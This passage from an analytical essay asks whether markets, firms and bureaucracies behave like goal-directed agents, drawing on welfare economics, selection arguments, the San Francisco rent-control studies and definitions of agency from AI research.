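Negishi (1960) gives a more general result in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. In his model, people earn income by selling what they own and from shares in firms. He assumes that additional goods never become more valuable to people as they get more of them, and that firms never become more productive just by growing. Under perfect competition, the equilibrium then maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their *marginal utility of income*, the utility that one more dollar would bring them.

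When Ann has $3 and Ben has $1, an extra dollar brings her 0.75 and him 1.5, so her weight is twice his. The apples are worth 2 × 2 = 4 with Ann and 1 with Ben, so she should have them. The pears are worth 2 with either of them, so the total is 6, the highest possible, however the pears are divided. Their budgets determine that Ann gets a quarter of the pears. When they have $2 each, their weights are equal.

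An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so rich people get larger weights. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on Negishi's article, calls this the market's social welfare function and points out that it gives the most weight to the desires of the people who need goods least.

In a Fisher market, the weights in *f* are the budgets, which we know before anyone trades. Negishi has to search for his weights because they depend on the equilibrium. For any set of weights, he finds the allocation with the highest weighted sum and the prices that go with it. At those prices, some people's goods cost more than their income, and others have money left over. He raises the weights of those with money left over, lowers the weights of those who overspent, and proves that some set of weights needs no further change.

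This makes the result much weaker evidence that a market has a goal. Under Negishi's assumptions, every outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. If we choose the weights after seeing the outcome, we learn that the market wasted nothing, but not that it was aiming at anything. Choosing them this way is close to inventing a function on which a stone scores highly. The weights will usually also change after a bad harvest or a new tax, so the market would then be maximising a different function.

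Some climate economists nevertheless build Negishi's weights into the models they use to recommend policy. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, observes that the weights hold the current distribution of income between world regions fixed, and that without them the best policy in the models would be to equalise incomes. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, measured the effect of the choice of weights in RICE, a climate model that divides the world into regions. Counting everyone's welfare equally raised the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15 per cent. When carbon prices could differ between rich and poor regions, equal weights cut total emissions by 21 per cent.

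The uniform price is higher mainly because of Africa, which has the fastest-growing population and suffers the most from each additional tonne of carbon. Lang calculates that Africa would prefer a carbon price more than twice the one the United States would prefer. Under Negishi's weights, which Lang compares to "one dollar, one vote", Africa's preference counts for little because Africans are poor.

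Even with Negishi's weights, the optimal carbon price in Lang's model is substantial. An unregulated market puts no price on carbon, so it doesn't maximise Negishi's function either. In Scott Alexander's simpler example, every fish farmer would earn more if they all used filters, which would raise any weighted sum of their profits with positive weights. So when people can harm each other without paying for it, the market may fail to maximise any such sum. Monopolies, missing markets and missing information can have the same effect. Hammond (1997) describes the perfectly competitive model as a theoretical ideal that may approximate reality, and a much stronger claim would not be justified.

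### When two rational people don't add up to one

In a Fisher market, prices don't affect how much money people have, but most people live on what they sell. Suppose a coffee grower has 60 kilos of coffee and a tea grower has 60 kilos of tea. The coffee grower wants to consume three kilos of coffee for every kilo of tea, and the tea grower wants the reverse. If a kilo of coffee costs the same as a kilo of tea, each grower wants 45 kilos of their own crop and 15 of the other. Together they want exactly the 60 kilos of each crop that they have.

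Now suppose coffee costs three times as much as tea. This makes the coffee grower richer and the tea grower poorer.

| | Coffee wanted | Tea wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee grower** | 54 | 18 |
| **Tea grower** | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 64 | 48 |

Tripling the price of coffee has increased the total demand for it. Both growers have consistent tastes, but if they were one person, that person would seem irrational. At equal prices they could have afforded 64 kilos of coffee and 48 of tea, but they chose 60 of each. At the higher price they could still have afforded 60 of each, but they chose 64 and 48.

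This market also doesn't correct itself. The growers have only 60 kilos of coffee, so at the higher price there is a shortage, and sellers normally respond to a shortage by raising the price. That makes the coffee grower richer still, and the shortage continues however high the price goes. If each grower's utility is the number of complete sets they have, where a set is three kilos of one drink and one of the other, then equal prices maximise the sum of their utilities. But if the price of coffee starts even slightly too high, it will move further away from the equal price. An equilibrium can therefore maximise a function without the market being an optimiser.

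The example is artificial, but in the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such behaviour is possible very generally. They studied *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. Three properties survive when the excess demand of many rational consumers is added up: small changes in prices cause only small changes in demand, the goods people want cost as much as the goods they have to sell, and only relative prices matter. Debreu showed that for any pattern with these properties, one can invent a group of rational consumers whose total demand follows it, at least while no price is too close to zero. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that assuming everyone is rational isn't enough to rule out strange market behaviour, though it doesn't show that real markets behave this way.

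Many economists avoided the problem by treating all the consumers in an economy as one "representative" person who maximises a single utility function. Kirman (1992) made the best-known attack on this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, concluding that this person "deserves a decent burial". The representative person does exist under some conditions, for example if each person divides their spending in the same proportions whatever their income, and each person's share of total income never changes. Those conditions hold in a Fisher market, which is why the result about Ann and Ben works, but Kirman thought few economists would find them plausible for a real economy. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative can have preferences with the same structure as everyone else's only if people's utility is linear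 in what they receive, so that the tenth slice of cake is worth as much as the first.

Even when a representative person exists, their preferences may be a poor guide to what is good for anyone. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative's choices match the combined choices of two people. The representative prefers the first of two situations, but both people prefer the second. An observer who inferred the group's goal from its total purchases would wrongly conclude that the group prefers the first.

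Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that strange patterns of total demand are still possible when everyone has the same tastes and nearly the same income. Variety in tastes can help more than similarity. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, which Kirman also reports, people's tastes are so spread out that total demand becomes well behaved and the market has a single stable equilibrium. The people in the example don't have to maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. Experiments with computer traders that bid at random also suggest that a market can be orderly without maximising traders. An orderly market is therefore poor evidence that either the people in it or the market itself maximises anything.

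### Markets that can't be cheated

In *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth offered financial markets as a counterexample to a claim many people have argued for, that any system which avoids sure losses must behave as if it maximised one utility function. A person is open to sure losses if, for example, they will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple. A trader could repeat these swaps until the person had no pennies left.

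His argument treats a market as a committee in which every member has a veto. A trade with an outsider goes through only if it leaves no member worse off. No series of trades can therefore return the committee to what it started with minus a loss, because some member would end up with less and would have vetoed one of the trades. But the committee's decisions depend on how wealth is divided among its members, which an outsider may not be able to see.

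Suppose a market contains 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice cares twice as much about a 1 per cent increase in her peppers as about a 1 per cent increase in her mushrooms, and Bob's preferences are the reverse. If Alice owns almost everything, the market will sell a mushroom for anything over half a pepper. If Bob owns almost everything, the price will be about two peppers. An outsider can therefore trade one pepper for one mushroom in the first case but not in the second, although the market has the same goods in both. No single utility function over the total number of peppers and mushrooms can explain both outcomes.

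Nate Soares, another AI researcher, had argued with Wentworth using the same two goods, and wrote up their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023). Soares replied that the utility function should cover who has which goods as well as how many there are, because a market can reasonably treat a gain for Alice differently from a gain for Bob. Wentworth answered that the market would still pass up sure gains. One outsider offers to take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another offers to give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, but if they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

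Soares thought that sufficiently clever traders would accept both offers, and that Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers. Wentworth came to agree with much of this, and *Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) withdraws part of his earlier argument and shows how a contract could remove the vetoes. In the new example, John and David are choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most. They start with mushroom, and the seller may offer anchovy and later pepperoni. John would veto the anchovy, and if they had anchovy, David would veto the pepperoni.

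If John and David each give up one veto in advance, they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If the seller made one of these offers more often than the other, the bargain would favour one of them. They can correct for this by drawing lots to decide whether each veto lapses, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people in a market have a reason to keep signing such contracts until the market behaves as if it had one utility function. They add that if economists are right that real markets don't have one, somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

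The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that a group doesn't need one utility function to avoid passing up sure gains. It can refuse any series of trades if another available series would be better for some members and worse for none. John and David would then accept the anchovy because they could foresee the pepperoni. Wentworth replied that this works only if they know in advance which offers they will get. Real traders rarely do, but they also rarely know enough to write a contract that covers every possible offer. Lawyers are expensive, and people can't sign a contract before birth to share the risk of being born poor. So the argument gives a reason to expect markets to become somewhat more like a single agent as contracts get cheaper, but much less reason to think that existing markets already behave like one. Soares accepted that many of today's systems are worse at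 taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses.

### Do firms maximise profit?

A firm is a better candidate than a market, because it has accounts that measure its profit and managers whose job is partly to raise it. But managers make mistakes and have other aims, so economists have often argued that competition makes firms maximise profit whether or not anyone in them is trying to.

Armen Alchian gave the classic version of this argument in 1950. It relies on *selection*, the survival and spread of firms that do well under given conditions. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be a day later without knowing how they chose. If the petrol stations moved to a different road, other travellers would get through, and it would look as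 if travellers had responded sensibly to the change.

Alchian thought the idea of maximum profit made little sense when nobody can know how a decision will turn out, and he didn't conclude that surviving firms maximise profit. Suppose one plan will certainly earn a firm $1 million, while another has an even chance of earning $3 million or nothing. The second plan earns more on average but may leave the firm with no profit. In Alchian's view, firms need some profit to survive, and for that they only have to do better than their actual competitors, so even a badly run firm may survive.

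Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay, comparing firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each leaf had worked out how to get the most sunlight, and to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the mathematics. He thought a business was unlikely to last long unless it behaved at least roughly as if it maximised its returns. He also held that we should judge this assumption by the accuracy of its predictions, not by asking managers how they make decisions. In the terms used earlier, this is an as-if reading of the firm.

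How closely selection brings firms to maximum profit depends on how quickly mistakes shrink a firm relative to its rivals. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn. One earns 10 per cent a year on its capital. If the other earns nothing, it will be half the size of the first in just over seven years. If it earns 9.8 per cent, a profit rate 2 per cent lower than the first firm's, this will take about 380 years. A takeover could work faster, but buyers usually pay well above the market price for a whole company, and a 2 per cent improvement in profits wouldn't cover the difference. Selection can therefore remove firms that make disastrous decisions while leaving many others some way short of maximum profit.

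Firms can also set prices that are quite wrong without losing much profit. Suppose a chain has two shops and pays $2 for each jar of coffee. At a price of *p* dollars, the shop in a rich suburb sells 100 − 10*p* jars a week and the shop in a poorer one sells 80 − 10*p*. The chain would profit most by charging $6 in the rich suburb and $5 in the poorer one.

| Pricing | Profit in rich suburb | Profit in poor suburb | Total |
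|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $5 | $160 | $90 | $250 |
| $5.50 in both | $157.50 | $87.50 | $245 |

With a single price of $5.50, both prices are wrong by about a tenth, but the chain loses only 2 per cent of its coffee profit.

In 2019 Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow published a study of how large American retail chains set prices. They used checkout records from 73 chains of grocery stores, drugstores and general discount stores, with more than 22,000 stores between them. They used sales at different prices to estimate how sensitive each store's customers were to price. They then calculated the prices that would make each store the most profit and compared them with the prices it charged.

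Most of the chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although incomes and competition varied widely across locations. Within the grocery chains, prices responded to differences in customers' price sensitivity only about a tenth as much as they would have if the chains had maximised profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year in profit. Uniform pricing also raised what poor households paid relative to rich ones, because customers in poorer areas tend to be more sensitive to price and would otherwise have paid less.

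The same study offers some support for Friedman. Differences in average prices between chains were roughly what profit maximisation would predict, with chains charging more overall when their customers were less sensitive to price. The chains seem to have got their general price level about right but neglected the differences between their own stores, as one would expect if selection acts much more strongly against large mistakes than small ones.

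The $16 million is a loss only relative to the prices DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated to be best, and their calculation may have left something out. People in the industry told them about managerial inertia, but also about concern for the brand, since customers may resent paying more than people in the next town. Other economists have suggested that uniform prices weaken competition. If a chain can't cut its prices in one town without cutting them everywhere, its local rivals have less to fear from it and can keep their own prices up. Retail managers have also said that setting prices store by store is difficult, and the sales data may be too noisy to show what each price should be.

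If one of these explanations is right, the chains might be maximising profit. But adding a hidden benefit each time a firm seems to forgo profit is like Dennett choosing his lectern's beliefs and desires to fit what it does anyway. The hidden benefit has to be something we could measure and might fail to find.

### What would settle the question

A retail chain could settle much of this with an experiment. It would set local prices in a random selection of towns for a year or two and keep uniform prices in the rest, then compare profits, including the cost of setting the prices and any losses from angry customers or rivals' price cuts. If local pricing earned less, uniform pricing was already the better policy. If it earned more and the managers adopted it everywhere, they had wanted more profit but hadn't known how to get it. If it earned more and the managers went back to uniform prices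 after seeing the results, the chain isn't maximising profit. Alchian and Friedman would then expect its shareholders or rivals to act if the loss were large enough, and what happened to the chain afterwards would test that prediction.

To test whether a market maximises a function, economists have to write down the function before seeing the outcome. In the wheat market, they could estimate buyers' tastes and budgets in ordinary years and use the estimates to predict prices and purchases after the next bad harvest. If the predictions were accurate without any change to the function's weights, and if prices returned to the predicted level after a disturbance, this would be good evidence that the market maximises the function. If the economists had to choose new weights after every harvest, the function would only describe what had already happened.

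An easier way to test whether a group of consumers behaves like one person is to search records of its total purchases for reversals like that of the coffee and tea growers, who chose each of two bundles when they could have afforded the other. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) use this kind of method. They report that earlier statistical work had found strong evidence against the representative consumer, but had relied on restrictive assumptions about the shape of people's demand. One clear reversal shows that the group isn't maximising a fixed utility function of its total purchases. Finding none proves less, particularly in a growing economy. If people can afford everything they bought last year and more, they never have to choose between the old bundle and the new one, so the records would contain no reversals however inconsistent the group was.

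## Whether institutions adapt to protect a goal when obstructed

An institution can fall well short of maximising anything and still defend a goal when obstructed. But almost everything reacts to interference somehow, so correcting course when disturbed is too loose a test for having a goal. Two definitions from AI research are more precise, and they lead to different conclusions about markets.

### A building crew and a mouse

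*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint imagines a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall, the crew puts up another and still finishes the house in the blueprint. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

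Flint applies the definition to the whole chamber, so he doesn't need to say which part does the optimising. Optimising systems differ in how much disruption they can withstand. A ball in a valley recovers from a push, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Optimising systems also differ in how easily they can be given a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball uphill instead, but no change that small would make the ball roll uphill by itself.

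A review published with the essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argues that if we ignore this, we have to treat pandemics and runaway global warming as the same kind of danger as AI, since bacteria spread and temperatures climb despite many disturbances.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition, in which an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability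 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left.

If the experimenters make the floor so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chooses, a mouse that has learned this will choose left to end up on the right. To find out whether it cares about the right-hand square or only about the cheese, the experimenters can make its chance of cheese the same wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the slippery floor, being on the right was only a means of getting the cheese. A stone that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug would, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

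### A thermostat, a coffee market and an insurer

A room with a thermostat is an optimising system by Flint's definition because it returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, which makes the room colder, so the cooler stays on. The thermostat doesn't adjust to the effect of its own switching, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler.

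The bread market that recovers from a flood also meets Flint's definition. Its target is even fairly easy to change, since a small tax on each loaf changes the price to which the market returns. But markets can fail the stricter test in the same way as the thermostat. In the example of the coffee and tea growers, the shortage of coffee continued however far the price rose, although cutting the price would have ended it. Anyone setting the price to end the shortage would eventually have tried cutting it, but in the example a shortage always raises the price, whether or not this helps.

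An insurance company can face a similar reversal. If it raises premiums to cover its losses, the customers with the safest houses may leave first, so it loses more on each remaining policy. A company whose actuaries notice this can stop raising premiums and start inspecting houses before it insures them. It then meets the definition, because it changes its method in response to a change in that method's effects.

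Selection is a better reason to think that markets adapt to protect a goal. In Alchian's example, travellers leave Chicago by different roads, and only those who find petrol get through. If the petrol stations move, different travellers get through, although nobody changes route. If every road had petrol, travellers would get through on all of them. The selection process adapts even though no single traveller does, much as a thermostat's designers adapt it when it cannot adapt itself. Selection may therefore make a market goal-directed even where its prices are not, though the only goal this suggests is whatever keeps firms in business.

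The proof that Kenton and colleagues' method correctly identifies agents assumes that each agent responds optimally to every change. Real firms don't always do so. The grocery chains in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's study adjusted their general price level about right but largely ignored differences between their own stores. A researcher who studied whole chains would therefore find an agent setting prices, while one who studied two stores in the same chain might find little evidence of one.

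Kenton and colleagues accept that the result can depend on which variables a researcher includes and how finely they are divided. In a common AI design they describe, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model treats these as two agents, with the critic aiming to predict accurately and the actor aiming for actions the critic rates highly. A coarser model has a single agent that aims for reward. Someone could likewise describe the same city as thousands of landlords or as one housing market, and compare how much each description predicts.

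### Rent control in San Francisco

In 1979 San Francisco limited rent increases in existing buildings but exempted those with four or fewer units if the owner lived there. Voters narrowly abolished the exemption in November 1994, which brought small buildings from 1979 or earlier under rent control, while those built from 1980 onwards remained exempt. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) uses this cutoff as a natural experiment. It compares small buildings from 1900–1979 with small buildings from 1980–1990 in the same postcodes, and tracks where their tenants later lived.

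The rent control law helped the tenants it covered stay in their homes. Five to ten years later, 18 per cent of tenants in uncontrolled buildings still lived at the same address, and the share was 3.5 percentage points higher among tenants with rent control. Most of those who stayed because of the law would otherwise have left the city.

Landlords could avoid rent control in several ways. They could evict tenants to move in themselves or to take a building off the rental market, or they could pay tenants to leave. They could then sell the flats to owner-occupiers, or replace the building with a new one, which the law didn't cover. In the long run, the number of renters in the newly controlled buildings fell by about 15 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the number under rent control fell by about 25 per cent. Where house prices rose fastest, the buildings lost 21 per cent of their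 renters, compared with 11 per cent elsewhere.

Diamond and colleagues estimate that the loss of rental housing raised rents across the city by 5.1 per cent. This figure is less certain than the others because it relies on a model of how people choose where to live, as well as on the comparison of buildings.

### Did the market respond, or the landlords?

After the law stopped rents from determining who got the flats, money began to determine it again through sale prices. This can look like the market defending itself. Elsewhere, price caps have led to queues, bribes and neglected repairs. Markets also outlast the people in them, contracts and stocks of goods carry the effects of past events forward, different restrictions lead to different responses, and trade usually recovers from disruption. In an animal, we would take such persistence and adaptation as signs of agency.

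A river also has all these features. It persists as its water is replaced, past floods have shaped its bed, it responds differently to a dam and a canal, and if someone blocks it, it takes another route to the sea. An apparently coordinated response may just be the sum of many small movements, each with its own local cause.

The details from San Francisco also fit the landlords better. *Who Pays for Rent Control?*, a companion paper by Diamond, McQuade and Qian, separated buildings with at least one corporate owner from those owned only by individuals.

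| Long-run effect of rent control | Individual owners | Corporate owners |
|---|---|---|
| Renters living under rent control | −14% | −64% |
| Renters in redeveloped buildings | +3% | +20% |
| Resident owners | +7% | +10% |
| Buildings converted to condominiums | +8 points | +4 points |

The first three rows are percentages of the buildings' earlier population. Diamond and colleagues think companies escaped the law more often because they could borrow more cheaply, which matters because rebuilding costs a lot before it brings in any money. Individuals had the higher rate only for conversions to condominiums, probably because more of them were exempt from a lottery that rationed permission to convert. The estimates are imprecise because companies owned fewer than a tenth of the buildings, and the gap in the first row is only about twice its standard error. But if the pattern is real, predicting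 it requires knowledge of the landlords' finances and legal position, and knowing the market's supposed goal wouldn't help.

The two descriptions could predict different results if the city paid every landlord the full difference between the controlled rent and the market rent. Landlords would then gain nothing by converting buildings to escape the law, so if their own interests explain the response, the extra conversions should stop. If the market were an agent that wanted flats to go to the highest bidder, it should look for another route, including through people with no reason of their own to cooperate. Some tenants might sublet their flats at a profit, but they too would be following their own interests. Until someone finds a response that people's own interests don't explain, "the market pushed back" is best read as shorthand for people acting on those interests.

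It is still useful shorthand. An economist could have predicted that some flats would leave the rental market without knowing which landlords would sell, and rents rose across the city without any landlord having to intend it. This is the kind of pattern Dennett thought his Martians would miss, and it fits the process reading.

The market's recovery was also incomplete. In the long run, about three-quarters as many people were still renting under the new controls as before the vote.

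A looser law seems to have provoked no response. UCLA Anderson Review's *All Things in Moderation, Including Rent Control?* reports on a 2026 working paper by Stuart Gabriel and Sayantani about a Californian law that limits annual rent increases to 5 per cent plus inflation, up to a maximum of 10 per cent. In San Diego they found no significant difference in condominium conversions between buildings the law covered and older buildings it didn't. Landlords who rarely want to raise rents by that much have little reason to escape the limit. But an agent would also ignore a limit that didn't obstruct it, so this result doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions.

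### A charity that ran out of polio

Bureaucracies have officials who can notice an obstacle and discuss what to do about it. The best-known example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been paralysed, founded it in 1938 to fight polio. It raised money through about three thousand local chapters and paid for the development of Jonas Salk's vaccine. In 1955 a huge trial showed that the vaccine worked, which meant the charity had nearly achieved its purpose.

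The sociologist David Sills studied volunteers at the polio charity now called the March of Dimes. In his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, he reported that many of them saw the organisation as more than a campaign against one disease, and he expected it to find a new purpose. The following year it took up birth defects. Sociologists call such a change of purpose *goal succession*, as distinct from *goal displacement*, in which an organisation's means, such as its rules or its own survival, gradually replace its original aim.

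If ending polio had been the charity's only goal, it should have closed once it achieved that. Its survival suggests that it had a further goal, which could have been self-preservation or children's health, since people who wanted children to be healthy would also have kept a successful fundraising organisation going. These two goals can be tested against each other only when the charity could do more for children by closing, for example by giving its money and volunteers to a better charity. The case also shows less about whether a goal can outlast the people who hold it than the insurance company's complete turnover of staff would, because Roosevelt's former law partner Basil O'Connor led the charity both before and after the change.

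Other organisations failed to adapt. In 1955 the sociologist Joseph Gusfield described how the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had campaigned for Prohibition, lost much of its standing. It had kept condemning alcohol after Prohibition was repealed and the middle class came to accept drinking. If we study only the organisations that are still prominent, we will overestimate how reliably bureaucracies protect themselves.

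### Do bureaus maximise their budgets?

The economist William Niskanen proposed a much more precise goal in 1971. He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, since pay, reputation and power tend to grow with it. The bureau knows what its work costs and how much the legislature would pay for it. The legislature doesn't know the costs, so it can only accept or reject the bureau's proposal.

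Suppose a food safety office carries out *Q* inspections a day at $60 each, and the legislature thinks they are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² dollars. The twentieth inspection is worth $61 and the twenty-first $59, so the legislature would do best with 20, which would cost $1,200 and be worth $1,600. But the office proposes 40, which cost $2,400 and are worth $2,400. The legislature is no worse off than with no inspections, so it accepts. The office ends up twice as large as it should be, and the $400 lost on the extra 20 inspections cancels the $400 gained from the first 20.

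Later work has challenged Niskanen's model. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that legislators can resist, for instance by not revealing how much they would be willing to pay. In 1989 Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that American federal employees earned little more for working in a growing agency, which undermines one of the main reasons for wanting growth. Julie Dolan reported in 2002 that senior federal executives wanted less spending than the general public did in most areas. Niskanen himself came to think that officials care mainly about the part of the budget they can spend as they like.

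The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials have a different goal, which is to do interesting policy work in a small office near the centre of power, and that they will happily hand large routine operations to someone else. This would explain why British civil servants went along with moving much of their departments' work into separate agencies, whereas Niskanen's theory predicts that they would have resisted. Both theories explain how officials respond to the reform by what they want.

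### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Some people would skip these questions and infer an institution's goal directly from its results. Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it "constantly fails to do".

Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in April 2025 in a post called "Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does". He argued that it would be absurd to say that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and let the rest die, or that the purpose of Ukraine's army was to fight Russia to a stalemate. He complained that people mostly use the slogan online to accuse institutions of intending their worst effects.

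Readers replied that Beer was warning managers not to trust mission statements. If a system produces the same bad result year after year and the people in charge leave it alone, they are at least willing to tolerate that result. Alexander thought the slogan was a misleading way to say this, if that was all it meant.

Kenton and colleagues' definition offers a way to settle particular cases, because it separates the effects a system adapts to bring about from those it merely has. If a better drug appears, a hospital will use it and fewer patients will die. Nobody at the hospital will try to bring the number of deaths back up, so the deaths are not a goal. By contrast, a city office with the official task of shortening the waiting list for housing might relax its rules on who can join each time the list gets shorter, after which the list and the office's budget recover. That would be good evidence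 that the office is protecting its budget.

Beer was right to look at behaviour instead of stated aims, but a single observed result is not enough to establish a system's purpose. San Francisco's rent control probably raised rents for people who moved to the city later. Read literally, Beer's slogan implies that raising those rents was one of the policy's purposes, though the voters who passed it presumably wanted the opposite.

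### Agents made of agents

A company and its employees can all meet the conditions for being an agent at the same time, and their goals can conflict. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, argued in 2024 that we lack adequate mathematics for this situation, which he calls *hierarchical agency*. Game theory describes how agents at the same level interact, and Kulveit wants a comparable theory for the relation between a whole and its parts. He wants it to represent the company and its employees with the same kind of mathematical object, allow them to have different beliefs, and let each have goals about the other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal.

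Existing theories partly address this. Mechanism design, for example, studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good result, but it treats the people as agents and the institution as a set of rules. A theory can be hierarchical without treating every level alike, so the AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers the term "coalitions", since a coalition can contain smaller coalitions of the same kind.

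One candidate is *active inference*, a neuroscience theory that Kulveit describes in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can correct it, or the body can act to make it true. For example, a person who expects to be holding a cup of tea reaches for the cup. Some expectations, such as a normal body temperature, hardly change, so they work like goals. Since the theory describes beliefs and goals in the same terms, it might also be able to describe a company and its staff in the same terms. Kulveit compares the theory's present state to that of quantum physics in the 1920s.

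Filan doubts that perception and action are so alike. A person who expects to see a cup could satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of one, but a picture wouldn't satisfy someone who wants tea. Institutions do sometimes satisfy predictions this way. A hospital that expects short waiting times can record them by starting to measure each wait later.

A simple model shows how two agents can each have a goal without having one together. It counts a choice as intended if some beliefs and preferences would make that choice the single best option. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty and the goalkeeper each toss a coin to choose left or right. Each toss makes sense if the player believes the other could guess any definite plan. But no shared goal would make two coin tosses the pair's single best option, because they could guarantee the result they liked most by agreeing on it. The model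 is worse at showing that a group does have a goal. If two strangers in different cities each order soup, their orders count as a joint intention, since one can always invent a preference for exactly that combination.

Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Ngo made some formal progress in 2025 with a theory of how agents can combine into a larger one. They represent an agent by the probabilities it would give to different outcomes, and treat the outcomes it makes more likely as those it prefers. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen that serves one soup a day. Left alone, the first would make tomato on 90 per cent of days, leek on 8 and fish on 2. The second would make tomato on 90 per cent, leek on 2 and fish on 8. The theory combines the cooks by multiplying their probabilities for each soup, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

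| | Tomato | Leek | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First cook alone** | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| **Second cook alone** | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| **Together** | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Each cook scores a day's soup by the logarithm of the probability they would have given it alone. On average, each scores −0.375 alone and −0.360 in the partnership. Both do better together, so neither has a reason to leave. Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved that a partnership can benefit both members when there are three or more possible outcomes, but not when there are only two. The combined kitchen is the same kind of object as each cook, so it could join a larger group, which is part of what Kulveit asked for.

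The theory applies most naturally to members who join because they gain by it. A clerk who signs an unjust refusal in order to keep a job may be worse off in every way except salary, and the theory doesn't explain how the company gets the clerk to sign. Even a single optimising system still has no accepted formal definition, according to *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group working on the problem, although people tend to feel that they know one when they see it.

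## Whether the people who fill the roles are interchangeable

The insurance company replaced its entire staff between 1995 and 2025 but still behaved in much the same way. One explanation is that its rules and incentives largely determine its behavior, so it matters little who works there. The strongest support for this comes from an experiment in which the traders in a market had no intelligence.

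### Traders who bid at random

In a *double auction*, buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and two traders make a deal when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Most modern stock exchanges work roughly this way. People who trade this way in laboratory experiments capture nearly all of the possible *gains from trade*, meaning the value of each item to its buyer minus its cost to the seller.

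Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*, tested this by replacing people with computer programs that made random offers. These *zero-intelligence traders* didn't seek profit, remember past trades or learn. Their only limit was that no program could buy an item for more than it was worth to that program, or sell one for less than it cost. This limit was enough to raise the share of possible gains they captured to nearly 100 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction is largely "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

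A market with four traders shows how this can happen. One buyer values a crate of apples at $10 and another at $5. One seller has costs of $3 a crate and another $8. Each wants to trade one crate. Their combined gain is largest, at $7, if the $10 buyer deals with the $3 seller and the other two stay out. Suppose a random buyer meets a random seller in each round. The buyer bids a random amount between zero and their value, and the seller asks for a random amount between their cost and $13. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and the rounds continue until no more trades are possible.

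| First trade | Chance | Total gain once trading ends |
|---|---|---|
| $10 buyer and $3 seller | 75% | $7 |
| $10 buyer and $8 seller | 12% | $4 |
| $5 buyer and $3 seller | 12% | $4 |

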